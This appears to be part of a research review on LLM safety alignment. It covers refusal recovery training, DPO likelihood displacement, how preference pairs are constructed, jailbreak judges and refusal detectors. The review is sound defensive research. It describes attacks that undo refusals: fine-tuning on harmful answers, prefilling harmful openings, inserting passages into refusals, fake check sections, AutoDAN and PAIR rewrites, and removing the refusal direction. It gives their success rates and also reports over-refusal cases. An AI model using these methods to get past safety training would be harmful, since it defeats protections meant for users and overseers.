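Harmful answers can also undo a model's refusals if the model is trained to imitate them. Qi and colleagues repeated an attack from 2023 by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Attack success rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. By then the model had seen each example only three or four times.

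The attack and a safety recovery example differ in which tokens the loss counts. The attack minimises −log π(h | x), which makes every token of the harmful answer more likely. The model had been refusing because safety training made the first few of these tokens improbable, and they receive the largest updates. A safety recovery example instead uses −log π(r | x, h≤k), where the harmful opening is part of the input and only the refusal counts towards the loss. If a developer forgot to exclude the harmful tokens from the loss, training would also make the harmful opening more likely, as the attack does. Preference training counts the harmful answer too, but makes it less likely. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) combines the two ideas by training the model to refuse after a harmful answer cut off at a random point and penalising harmful text.

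Qi and colleagues tested the role of the first tokens by penalising changes to the model's predictions during fine-tuning. With a strong penalty on the first five tokens and a weak one afterwards, training on the 100 harmful examples raised attack success only to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. With the weak penalty on every token, attack success reached 86.2%. This is better evidence for shallow alignment than the divergence curves, because they changed how the early tokens were treated and measured the effect on safety.

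Safety recovery examples gave less protection against this attack. The improved model still gave harmful answers to 55.2% of requests after ordinary fine-tuning on the harmful examples. After fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries, it gave harmful answers to 2.1% of requests, compared with 23.4% for the original model.

That result concerns plain requests, and the ability to refuse after a harmful opening appears to be more fragile. Zhang and colleagues took a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to recover from harmful openings and fine-tuned it on Alpaca's harmless instructions. After 50 steps, its refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens had dropped from 90% to 10%. Developers often fine-tune models on harmless data, so they may have to do recovery training last or repeat it.

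### Refusing late in an answer

To test longer openings, Zhang and colleagues needed longer harmful answers than well-aligned models will write. They fine-tuned a GPT model through OpenAI's service to answer every harmful request, with answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens. They then gave other models the beginning of these answers and looked for a refusal in the next 50 tokens.

Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens, while models with recovery training refused about 40% of the time after 500. Gemma-2-9B with the training refused between 47% and 61% of the time after 500 tokens, depending on the set of requests, compared with at most 1.3% without it. Some protection therefore remained well beyond 100 tokens, the longest harmful opening Qi and colleagues used, but it weakened as the opening got longer. Refusals were identified by refusal phrases, so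 a response that turned to something harmless without saying so would not have been counted.

Recovery training also did little against some disguised requests. AutoDAN, which rewrites prompts automatically, succeeded 94% of the time against the recovery-trained Gemma and 92% against the original. In such cases the model may never treat the request as harmful.

Internal activations may help explain why a model carries on with an answer it would have refused to start. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) found that harmful and safe requests were easy to tell apart in the activations before the answer began, but after an agreeable opening, a simple classifier did only slightly better than chance. Zhang and colleagues found that the information is still there but hard to detect at ordinary tokens. When they inserted the markers that normally open the model's turn into the middle of an answer, a simple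 classifier using the activations at those markers identified harmful answers with over 99.5% accuracy.

The markers also restored refusals without any training. Every 100 tokens or so, the software can copy the answer so far, add the markers and have the model generate up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the answer stops there. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate after 500 harmful tokens rose to more than 95%. The model had apparently learned to refuse at the start of its turn, and the markers gave it another start.

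Lyu and colleagues challenged a different assumption, that harmful text comes first. They let a model begin with a proper refusal, inserted a short harmful passage at a random point and had the model continue. This attack succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat more than 75% of the time. Recovery training reduced the success rate to between 18% and 34%, depending on the length of the passage, but was clearly less effective than it was against prefilling.

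They then trained on interrupted refusals. For each example, they tried 32 insertion points, picked the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text rather than refuse, and trained it to refuse from there. The success rate of attacks with inserted passages fell to between 3% and 6%. Against ordinary prefilling, the new training did about as well as recovery training on Llama 2 but somewhat worse on Gemma-2-9B, so neither kind of example fully replaces the other. Both attacks require writing into the model's answer, which users of a hosted chatbot usually can't do.

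### Moving the decision to refuse

If a model reasons before it answers, the harmful text can also be placed in its reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that starts the model's reasoning with a bad passage and rewards the model for reaching a good answer anyway. For harmful requests, the passage comes from a weakly aligned model or a helpful-only model (one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse). For harmless requests, the passage is overcautious, so the model also practices recovering from needless refusal. Qi and colleagues' examples don't include this kind of practice.

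*ShallowDefend* (2026) accepts that safety concentrates at the start of a model's output and uses this. It trains a model to write an explicit decision before its reply. Experiments confirm that the decision controls what follows, so it is an obvious target for anyone who can overwrite it.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, use a method called Answer-Then-Check. They train a model to summarise the answer it would give, check the summary against safety policies, and then either answer or refuse, with only this last part shown to the user. They argue that a disguised request can look innocent while the answer to it reveals the harm. Their dataset has about 80,000 examples, many of them based on WildJailbreak. For harmful requests, an uncensored model wrote the answers and another model condensed each to one to five sentences.

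Unlike safety recovery examples, this data trains the model to write harmful text, since the summary is part of what it imitates. Even so, across plain requests and seven attacks, the judge rated 90.5% of the final answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct safe, up from 50.1% before training. Imitating harmful text may therefore do less damage when a check always follows it. Refusals of safe XSTest questions fell from 6.4% to 2.8%, but the MMLU score also fell, from 69.1% to 66.3%. A version trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for safe summaries as well as safe answers, gave safe final answers 99.3% of the time.

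Cao and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned model against an attack they call prefilling. They added a fake check section, empty and already finished, to the end of the prompt, which might lead the model to skip the real one. Averaged over plain requests and three attacks, the share of safe answers fell from 96.3% to 92.7%. Attack success therefore doubled, from 3.7% to 7.4%, though they present the loss as small. Most of the drop came from combining prefilling with PAIR, in which an attacker model rewrites the request. Safe answers in that case fell from 89.8% to 78.3%. They suggest rejecting any request that contains the section markers. This would stop the fake check but not Qi and colleagues' attack, which supplies the beginning of a harmful answer and needs no markers.

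## What makes a pair of responses useful, 2024 to 2026

Unlike safety recovery training, preference training counts both responses towards the loss and rewards the model for widening the gap in likelihood between them. That gap can widen without the model becoming safer. If the two responses are too alike, training can make refusals less likely. If they differ in an irrelevant way, such as who wrote them, the model may learn little beyond that difference.

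### A wider gap between two less likely answers

In the earlier SimPO example, the refusal starts with an average log-likelihood of −0.8 per token and the harmful answer with −0.5. Training moves them to −0.4 and −1.4, which gives a loss of about 0.13. Averages of −1.2 and −2.2 would give the same loss, because the gap is still 1.0, but the refusal would be less likely than before training. If the refusal has 10 tokens, its probability starts at about 0.03% and would rise to 1.8% with an average of −0.4 or fall to 0.0006% with −1.2.

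Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. By their definition, it occurs when training reduces the loss over a dataset D while the chosen responses become less likely on average:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\log\pi_{\mathrm{after}}(y_c\mid x)\;<\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\log\pi_{\mathrm{before}}(y_c\mid x)$$

DPO's reference model does not prevent both responses from losing probability, because the loss uses it only to measure the gap between them before training. The lost probability has to go to other text, which is harmless if that text is a refusal in different words. Razin and colleagues call the displacement catastrophic when the probability goes to text that is much worse than the chosen response, such as text with the opposite meaning.

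One experiment produced a catastrophic case with a single prompt and one-word answers. The prompt asked a small model, OLMo-1B, whether it would make a certain statement, and DPO trained it to prefer "No" to "Never". The average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40. By step 25, almost all the probability had moved to a lower-case "no", but a developer who stopped training early would have had a model that often said yes.

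This happens because a model scores each token by the inner product of the token's vector with the model's internal state. Training on this pair moves the internal state along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Intuitively, the negative meaning the two words share cancels out, and the remaining direction can favour unrelated or opposite words.

### Training on two refusals

Two refusals of the same request are similar in the way "No" and "Never" are, only longer. Razin and colleagues tested pairs like this on two aligned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, using unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench. They sampled two answers to each request from the model they were going to train, and a judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If one answer refused and the other complied, the refusal became the chosen response. If both refused or both complied, a general-purpose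 reward model picked the better one.

Both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the requests. DPO on the resulting pairs cut the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. The data contained nothing about helpfulness, so the drop did not come from a trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

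Breaking ties at random gave similar results, which suggests that the reward model's rankings were not the cause. Razin and colleagues also trained separate copies of the model on the pairs with two refusals and on the pairs with two compliant answers. Refusal rates dropped in both cases, much as they had with the full dataset.

### Measuring how alike two responses are

Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from their analysis, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). At each position in a response, the model computes a vector h from which it predicts the next token. CHES adds up these vectors for each response and compares the sums:

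$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle s_c,s_r\rangle-\lVert s_c\rVert^2,\qquad s_c=\sum_{k=1}^{|y_c|}h(x,y_{c,<k}),\quad s_r=\sum_{k=1}^{|y_r|}h(x,y_{r,<k})$$

The first term is large when the sums for the chosen and rejected responses are long and point the same way. The second term subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's sum. A higher score means the responses are more alike, and the theory predicts that the chosen response will lose more probability.

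A version for responses of unequal length replaces the sums with averages. Suppose the vectors have only two dimensions and the chosen refusal averages (1, 0). If the rejected response is another refusal, averaging (0.9, 0.1), the score is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. A harmful answer averaging (0.2, 0.8) lowers the score to 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, which makes the pair safer to train on.

The theory gives each pair of positions its own coefficient, but the CHES score simplifies this by setting them all to one, although almost a third of the measured coefficients were negative. Even so, when Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs from general preference data, the chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict this drop, and neither did comparing only the final vectors.

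They then filtered the refusal data, keeping the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the chosen response, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. The filter worked when it kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when it kept more.

Five percent of this dataset is about 18 pairs, less than one training batch. A random 5% would have been a useful control, since training on so few pairs could hardly have done as much damage as training on the full dataset. But so little training would not obviously explain why refusals increased. As expected, pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer also tended to score lower than pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers.

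Further support comes from "gold" pairs, in which people had labelled one answer to each request as a refusal and the other as compliant. Training on these made the chosen refusals more likely, and refusal rates did not fall. The learning rate was a fifth of that used for the sampled pairs, which may also have affected the results.

### Why a harmful completion helps

These results make the shortage of harmful answers more serious. A developer who samples two answers from a well-aligned model will mostly get two refusals, and training on them may undo some of the model's safety. Discarding those pairs avoids that risk but leaves little data. If every request had the 2.15% harmful rate that Chae and colleagues reported for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only about 4% of two-answer samples would contain one harmful answer and one safe one. Using a jailbreak to obtain the harmful answer produces a pair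 that differs in whether the model complies, which is the distinction refusal training is meant to teach.

The unadjusted CHES score tends to increase with the length of the rejected response, because the inner products between a model's vectors are nearly always positive. Harmful answers are usually longer than refusals, so the theory would predict more displacement than the length-adjusted score suggests. The gold pairs are reassuring on this point, assuming their refusals were also shorter than the harmful answers.

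SimPO may reduce the risk further. It divides by response length, so when β = 2.5, a 10-token refusal has a weight of 0.25 and a 250-token harmful answer has a weight of 0.01. Razin and colleagues prove that giving the chosen response the larger weight pushes its likelihood up. However, they did not test SimPO, and a larger weight makes displacement less likely but does not rule it out.

### Who wrote the two answers

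Wang and colleagues found that pairing a careful answer from a strong model with an answer from the weaker model in training works badly, though a developer might try it to make the pairs more distinct. They fine-tuned six base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples each. They then built pairs in seven ways from the same 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts and trained the models on them with DPO.

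The table averages the results over the six models. The harmful rate is the share of answers that GPT-4o gave the worst of five scores. The keyword measure counts every answer without a familiar refusal phrase. All figures are percentages.

| Chosen and rejected responses | What decided the label | Harmful rate | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer and the model's own | Source | 57 | 86 |
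| GPT-4o's answer and the model's own | Source | 54 | 77 |
| Larger model's answer and the model's own | Source | 55 | 85 |
| Best and worst from six small models | Reward model | 28 | 63 |
| Best and worst from eleven models | Reward model | 22 | 36 |
| Original SafeRLHF pairs | Human annotators | 26 | 74 |
| Best and worst of the model's own answers | Reward model | 14 | 54 |

Pairs written entirely by the model being trained gave the lowest harmful rate for all six models. Wang and colleagues describe these figures as attack success, but they tested 100 AdvBench requests with no attack added, so the results show how often the models refuse plain requests. A single answer changes a model's rate by one percentage point. Training on prompts from HH-RLHF instead of SafeRLHF gave a similar ranking.

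With GPT-4o's answers as the chosen responses, the DPO loss fell to almost zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate the chosen from the rejected responses with hardly any overlap. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to tell GPT-4o's writing from its own. The gradient shrinks as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens, so the model soon learns nothing more from pairs it can tell apart by style. When both responses came from the model itself, they were harder to separate, and the loss fell slowly.

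Researchers tried to find the feature that made the two responses in each pair easy to tell apart, using pairs of a human-preferred answer and the model's own. The rate of harmful responses started at 51%. It was 49% after they matched the average lengths of the two responses, 60% after they removed leftover formatting, and 53% after they kept only pairs with equally relevant answers. None of these features was the main cause of the harmful responses.

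The labeling is another possible explanation. In the three worst methods, the model's own answer was always the rejected response, regardless of its content. The models already had some safety training and would sometimes have refused, and in those cases DPO trained them against their own refusals. The fairest comparison is between the three methods that used a reward model, which had harmful rates of 28%, 22% and 14%. Using only the model's own answers still does best, but by much less than the comparison with GPT-4o pairs suggests.

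On the keyword measure, however, pairs drawn from eleven models did as well as or better than self-written pairs for all six models. Wording may explain the difference, because a model trained on its own answers can decline without a stock apology. In one published example, such a model called the request inappropriate for the platform and refused to help. GPT-4o's judgement is more informative in such cases, but the size of the difference between the two measures is a reason not to rely on either alone.

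Wang and colleagues do not report how often the models gave harmful responses before preference training, so the GPT-4o pairs may have made the models more harmful or merely failed to improve them. The experiments also do not show how the safety pairs affected general ability, because general ability was tested only on models trained with a separate set of general prompts. Average scores in that test stayed within about two points of each other, but Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU after training on GPT-4o pairs, compared with 47% after training on the general dataset's original pairs.

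### Different in compliance, alike in style

Razin and colleagues' gold pairs are an apparent exception, since they worked well even though many different models wrote them. Each gold pair combined a random refusal with a random compliant answer from the same collection of models. Some of those models would have refused more often than others, so knowing which model wrote a response was only a partial clue to its label. When GPT-4o writes every chosen response and the model in training writes every rejected one, knowing which model wrote a response is enough to determine its label.

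The two responses in a useful pair should therefore differ in whether they comply with the request and otherwise be as similar as possible. Developers such as NVIDIA can build pairs from several models' answers, as long as authorship, length or tone doesn't predict which response is the chosen one. A simple way to avoid this problem is to have the model being trained write both responses, which a jailbreak makes possible even if the model normally refuses. Whether RAAI's pairs meet this standard depends on how the injected phrase affects the style of the answer.

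Wang and colleagues also found that safety was best when a linear classifier could separate the responses moderately well. This finding is less useful as a rule for choosing pairs, because a stock refusal and a detailed harmful answer are easy to tell apart even when the same model wrote both, and training should teach that distinction. Accuracy also does not show whether the classifier relies on compliance or on something incidental. Even pairs that differ only in compliance might still produce the shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues described.

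### Adjusting the weight of each response

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, look for the problem in how well the model understands each response. They measure this by mutual information, which is how much a request reduces the model's average uncertainty about the next token:

$$I(x,y)=H(y)-H(y\mid x)$$

H(y) is the uncertainty without the request, and H(y | x) is the uncertainty with it. For unsafe requests in PKU-SafeRLHF, safe responses generally had higher mutual information than unsafe ones.

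Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 pairs, equally divided between safe and unsafe requests, split them at the median difference in mutual information, and ran ordinary DPO on each half. Like the GPT-4o pairs, the less balanced half was easier to fit, with wider gaps between chosen and rejected responses during training, but taught the model less about safety. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share of safe answers was higher with the more balanced half, by 1.28 points on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, and by 4 points on the unsafe questions in XSTest. These differences are small, and pairs with a large imbalance may differ from the rest in other ways, such as topic or length.

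Their method, Balanced DPO, keeps all the pairs and puts a weight on each response inside the DPO loss:

$$\lambda_c=\frac{2\,I(x,y_r)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_c)^{\alpha}+I(x,y_r)^{\alpha}},\qquad \lambda_r=\frac{2\,I(x,y_c)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_c)^{\alpha}+I(x,y_r)^{\alpha}}$$

With the paper's setting of α = 1.5, if the chosen response has twice the mutual information of the rejected one, the chosen response gets a weight of 0.52 and the rejected one gets 1.48. Another factor keeps the overall strength of each update close to that of ordinary DPO.

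The table gives the share of StrongReject requests that each model answered safely, in percent.

| Model | Untrained | DPO | SimPO | Balanced DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 80.5 | 84.0 | 78.9 | 92.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.1 | 70.3 | 61.1 | 73.5 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 73.6 | 85.6 |

Balanced DPO did best on all three models and changed general scores little. Qwen2, for example, scored 72.7% on GSM8K, compared with 71.2% before training. But the weights alone raised the Qwen2 result by only 1.3 points over DPO. Most of the gain appeared when Zhao and colleagues also added the scaling factor, so the imbalance in mutual information may not be the main reason for the improvement. They used only the unsafe half of XSTest, which cannot detect over-refusal.

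Balanced DPO is also in tension with the theory of likelihood displacement. For most unsafe requests, it gives the refusal the smaller weight, which Razin and colleagues' analysis implies will lower the refusal's likelihood. Zhao and colleagues report the gap between the responses but not the likelihood of each, so the likelihood of refusals may have fallen in their runs without making the model less safe.

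Chae and colleagues use SimPO for RAAI, so its results matter here. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, SimPO did worse than DPO on all three models and left Qwen2 slightly less safe than before training. Under PAIR attacks, Mistral gave safe answers to 12% of 50 requests after SimPO, compared with 32% before training and 72% after DPO. But SimPO needs a low learning rate, and Zhao and colleagues apparently used the same rate for every method. Their pairs also came from an existing dataset, and half of them concerned harmless requests. These results are a reason to test SimPO against DPO on jailbreak-generated pairs, but they don't show which would do better.

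### Good pairs that teach less refusal

Even well-matched pairs can train the wrong behavior if too many of them reward compliance. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) built pairs from the answers of a single model, Qwen3.5-9B, which they had instructed to be direct, cautious or extremely cautious. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model recorded simple facts about each request and answer, such as the topic and whether the answer was a refusal. Eight fixed rules turned these facts into a verdict, and the answer with the better verdict became the chosen response. Anyone can trace a label to the facts and the rule that produced it.

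Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma-4-12B-it with DPO on 465 of these pairs, five times with different random seeds. Refusal of toxic prompts fell from 86.1% before training to an average of 85.0%. Over-refusal, measured on harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, fell from 45.2% to 40.8%.

A likely reason is that the data had 373 pairs in which a helpful answer was chosen over an unjustified refusal, and only 90 in which a refusal was chosen over a harmful answer. Style may also have played a part. The answer written under the strictest instruction was rejected in 346 pairs and chosen in 75, so a model could have learned to avoid that cautious style whatever the request.

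This explanation is unconfirmed because no experiment isolated the effect of the proportions. The drop in refusals of toxic prompts is also small, about 7 of 655, and Lyu and Rahmani evaluated the untrained model later, with a different script and machine. They detected refusals by matching patterns in the first 400 characters of each response, so a response that counted as compliant could still have been safe.

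The design is better suited to measuring the effect of labels, because Lyu and Rahmani could change the labels without changing the pairs or random seeds. When the Llama model judged the answers directly, it reversed the preference in 93 of 443 pairs. Training on its labels gave an over-refusal rate of 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for the rule-based labels, but there was no detectable difference in refusal of toxic prompts.

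Recording how each label was produced does not make it correct. In a set of 200 prompts, the Llama model marked 43 as requests for step-by-step instructions when human annotators had not. Under the rules, that mistake can change the label of an answer on a sensitive topic from helpful to harmful. The model also failed to classify 8 of the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, and returned refusals or messages of support instead. When Lyu and Rahmani had two other models describe the requests, 46 of the 465 labels reversed with one and 40 with the other.

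## Detecting that a model is about to refuse

Lyu and Rahmani's pattern matching is the oldest type of refusal detector, which looks for stock phrases in finished text. Later methods use a judge to read the whole answer, or look for a refusal signal inside the model before or while it writes. Anyone who uses a jailbreak to build training pairs may need both an early signal to time the attack and a later check on what it produced.

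### Phrase lists

Early jailbreak studies counted an attack as successful if the answer did not begin with a phrase from a list of refusal phrases. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used 12 phrases, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", and counted an answer as a refusal if any appeared anywhere in it. Phrase matching needs only the finished text, takes almost no compute and always gives the same result.

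Matching responses against a list of refusal phrases also makes mistakes in both directions. Arditi and colleagues give the example of a model that was asked for proof that the Earth is flat and explained that it is round. This counts as compliance because the answer contains no listed phrase. Another model's response counts as a refusal because it opened with "As an AI language model, I cannot", even though it then outlined the harmful plan.

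Lists of refusal phrases fail almost completely on some models. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) found in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* that OLMoE-1B-7B puts "As an AI" in front of answers that comply, while Qwen2.5-3B refuses by changing the subject. They also report an audit of 135 answers from several models to harmful requests, all of which a phrase list had counted as compliant. Only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in words not on the list.

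### Judges that read the whole answer

A judge also needs the finished answer and no access to the model that wrote it, but each verdict requires running another model. Chao and colleagues compared five judges against a phrase list on 300 pairs of prompts and answers that three experts had labelled.

| Method | Agreement with experts | Harmless answers counted as jailbreaks | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
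| Phrase list | 56.0 | 64.2 | 9.1 |
| Llama Guard | 72.0 | 9.0 | 60.9 |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3 | 26.8 | 12.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7 | 13.2 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4 | 90.3 | 10.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7 | 11.6 | 5.5 |

The phrase list looks worse here than it would on harmful requests alone, because a third of the examples were harmless requests from XSTest, and a phrase list counts any harmless answer without an apology as a jailbreak. The percentages imply about 122 false positives, up to 100 of which could have come from those examples. But *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports a similar gap on 100 answers to AdvBench requests. A keyword judge had a false positive rate of 53.2%, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4, and both missed 13.2% of the harmful answers.

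Chae and colleagues used Llama Guard, StrongREJECT, GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service, which do not all measure the same thing. Llama Guard is a Llama model fine-tuned to recognise unsafe content in categories such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm, but unsafe content does not necessarily help anyone. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) points out that, for moderation classifiers in general, a toxic answer may still ignore the request, while a useful harmful answer may be written in neutral language.

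StrongREJECT measures how much an answer would help with the harmful request. It scores refusals as 0. For other answers, a language model rates how specific and convincing they are, and StrongREJECT combines the ratings into a score between 0 and 1.

GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, so what it measures depends on its instructions. Chae and colleagues told it to reply with one word, "harmful" or "safe", and showed it only the answer, so it could not check whether the answer did what the user had asked. An affectionate message to a stranger, for instance, might come from a dating guide or a romance scam.

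These differences are large. On JailbreakBench requests with no attack, Llama Guard and the moderation service each labelled 21% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers harmful, while StrongREJECT labelled 44% harmful and GPT-4o 49%. On HEx-PHI, StrongREJECT labelled 11.9% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers harmful and Llama Guard 1.1%. Chae and colleagues report average harmful rates that combine all four judges, so these averages do not correspond to any single definition of harm.

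Mu tested six judges on two sets of answers with human labels, using the same underlying language model for the five that needed one. The first set had 400 answers from four models under five attacks. A judge called JADES agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of them, StrongREJECT on 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier on 88.3%. JADES splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each.

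The second set had 330 answers from GPT-4o mini and left out explicit refusals, which are easy to judge. JADES scored 95.2% and StrongREJECT 93.0%. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, scored 85.5%. But only 73 of the answers were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that labeled every answer a failure would have scored 77.9%. About a third of the answers that JailbreakBench's judge counted as jailbreaks were failures according to the human labels.

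The first set might have favoured JADES because both came from the same work, but JADES also did best on the second set, which came from the developers of a rival judge. Mu did not test Llama Guard or GPT-4o, and ran StrongREJECT with the shared language model instead of StrongREJECT's fine-tuned scorer.

Other evidence on general-purpose judges is mixed. In *GuidedBench* (2025), GPT-4o agreed with one expert on 92.5% of 700 answers and with another on 88.5%, while the experts agreed with each other on 93.4%. In *MultiBreak* (2026), which tests attacks spread over several turns of conversation, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with people on 91.3% of its own answers but only 13.4% of those from DeepSeek-7B. It rarely called a harmless DeepSeek answer harmful, so it must have missed most of the harmful ones. Llama Guard marked many harmless answers unsafe in *MultiBreak*, but the original version missed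 most jailbreaks in Chao and colleagues' test. A judge's error rate on one model or attack is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on another.

### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues found a signal that is available before the model writes its first word. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through a model and recorded the activations at the fixed tokens that follow the request and open the model's turn. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

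$$r=\frac{1}{|D_{\mathrm{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\mathrm{harmful}}}h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\mathrm{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\mathrm{harmless}}}h(x)$$

Here h(x) is the activation vector for request x at one layer and one token position. Each combination of layer and position gives a candidate. The selected candidate was the one whose removal reduced refusals most, among those that caused refusals when added and barely changed the model's predictions on harmless requests when removed.

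In 13 models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the chosen direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous". This is strong evidence that the direction helps cause refusals and isn't merely correlated with them.

To use the direction as a detector, researchers measure how closely a new request's activations point along it:

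$$s(x)=\frac{h(x)\cdot r}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

Arditi and colleagues tried this on Qwen 1.8B with 128 harmful requests that it normally refused. The similarity was high for the plain requests and stayed high when they added random text. When they added a suffix that worked as a jailbreak, the similarity fell to about the level of harmless requests. This is correct for a refusal detector, since the model was no longer going to refuse, but it would be a serious fault in a detector of harmful requests.

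The method requires access to activations, so outsiders can use it only on open-weight models. It must also be set up separately for each model. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, reads activations at the last token of the prompt in Qwen3-8B but at the fifth from last in Llama-3.1-8B.

One direction may not cover every refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies different directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for safety refusals are closer to each other than to those for refusals where the model lacks an ability or enough information. According to *Minionese* (2026), a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal.

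Mishra and colleagues tested the detector on 15 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used reworded harmful and harmless prompts, and set each detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused. Refusal directions, read just before the answer began, caught 40% to 45% of the harmful prompts. The models themselves refused 32%, as counted by a phrase list, and a detector based on the probability that the answer would open with a refusal word caught 31%.

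Mishra and colleagues conclude that a refusal direction gives a better early estimate of refusal than either alternative. However, they measured how many harmful prompts it caught, not how accurately it predicted refusals, which would require checking its predictions against judgements of full answers. Much of its advantage came from answers that the phrase list had wrongly counted as compliant.

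### The probability of refusal words

Token probabilities give an early sign of refusal and don't require access to activations. To save time, Arditi and colleagues picked one or two tokens that usually open a refusal in each model family and added up those tokens' probabilities at the start of the answer. For Llama 3, the only token was "I", as in "I cannot".

RAAI applies this idea at every step of the answer instead of only at the first token, and it uses a list of about 20 words instead of one or two tokens. Chae and colleagues built a separate list for each model.

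1. They gave the model 2,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and collected its safe answers.
2. They took the first sentence of each answer and found the ten most frequent words.
3. They added common negations and related words, such as "not", "never", "sorry" and "unable", to improve coverage.

While the model writes, the software computes the average probability of the listed words at each step t:

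$$P^{(t)}=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{v\in W}\pi(v\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

W is the list, x is the request and y_{<t} is the answer so far. The detector fires when P^{(t)} exceeds a threshold, and RAAI then inserts its phrase. Chae and colleagues set the threshold at 0.001 for every model.

The lists share 14 words and differ in the rest because the models phrase their refusals differently. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses bluntly. Its ten most common openings all begin with "I can't" and together account for 1,119 answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tends to apologise, most often with "I'm sorry, but I cannot". Mistral-7B-Instruct often starts with a preamble such as "It's important to note that", so its list contains "important", "note" and "clarify".

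The timing also varies by model. The detector usually fires at the first or second step for Qwen and around the third for Llama, though it sometimes fires as late as step 14 or 16. In both published Llama pairs, the original text breaks off after "I can", just before the token that would complete "can't". Chae and colleagues report that Mistral usually refuses later, but the detector fires within the first few tokens in both published Mistral pairs.

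### What the threshold means

Llama's list has 21 words, so their average probability exceeds 0.001 when their total probability exceeds 0.021. If "not" has a probability of 0.015 and the other 20 words share 0.004, the total is 0.019 and the detector does not fire. The paper's pseudocode does not divide by the number of words, although the surrounding text describes an average. That version would fire when the total exceeds 0.001, a threshold 21 times lower, so it would fire in this example.

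Both thresholds are low. At a total of 0.021, the model still gives almost 98% of the probability to words not on the list. Some of the listed words are also common in ordinary writing. Llama's list includes "help", "information", "answer" and "support". If a model has written "I'd be happy to" and gives "help" a probability of 0.9, the average is at least 0.043, more than 40 times the threshold. "But", "no" and "not" would set off the detector in almost any long answer.

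Chae and colleagues ran RAAI only on harmful requests, where a false alarm does less damage than it would in a chatbot. At worst, RAAI interrupts a model that was going to comply anyway. They judged the detector by the harmful answers that followed, which does not show how often the model was actually about to refuse when the detector fired.

Correctly detecting that a model is about to refuse does not show why it is refusing. Some of Qwen's common openings, such as "I don't have access to", concern its abilities rather than safety. In *Prefix Guidance*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) made the Vicuna model begin every answer with "I'm sorry, but I cannot". After a harmful request, Vicuna then objected on ethical or legal grounds, while after a harmless one it made up an excuse, such as an incomplete list. Because the opening was the same in both cases, they trained a separate classifier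 to read the next 50 tokens.

Chae and colleagues tested four thresholds with Llama on JailbreakBench's 100 requests. The table gives the harmful rate in percent according to two judges.

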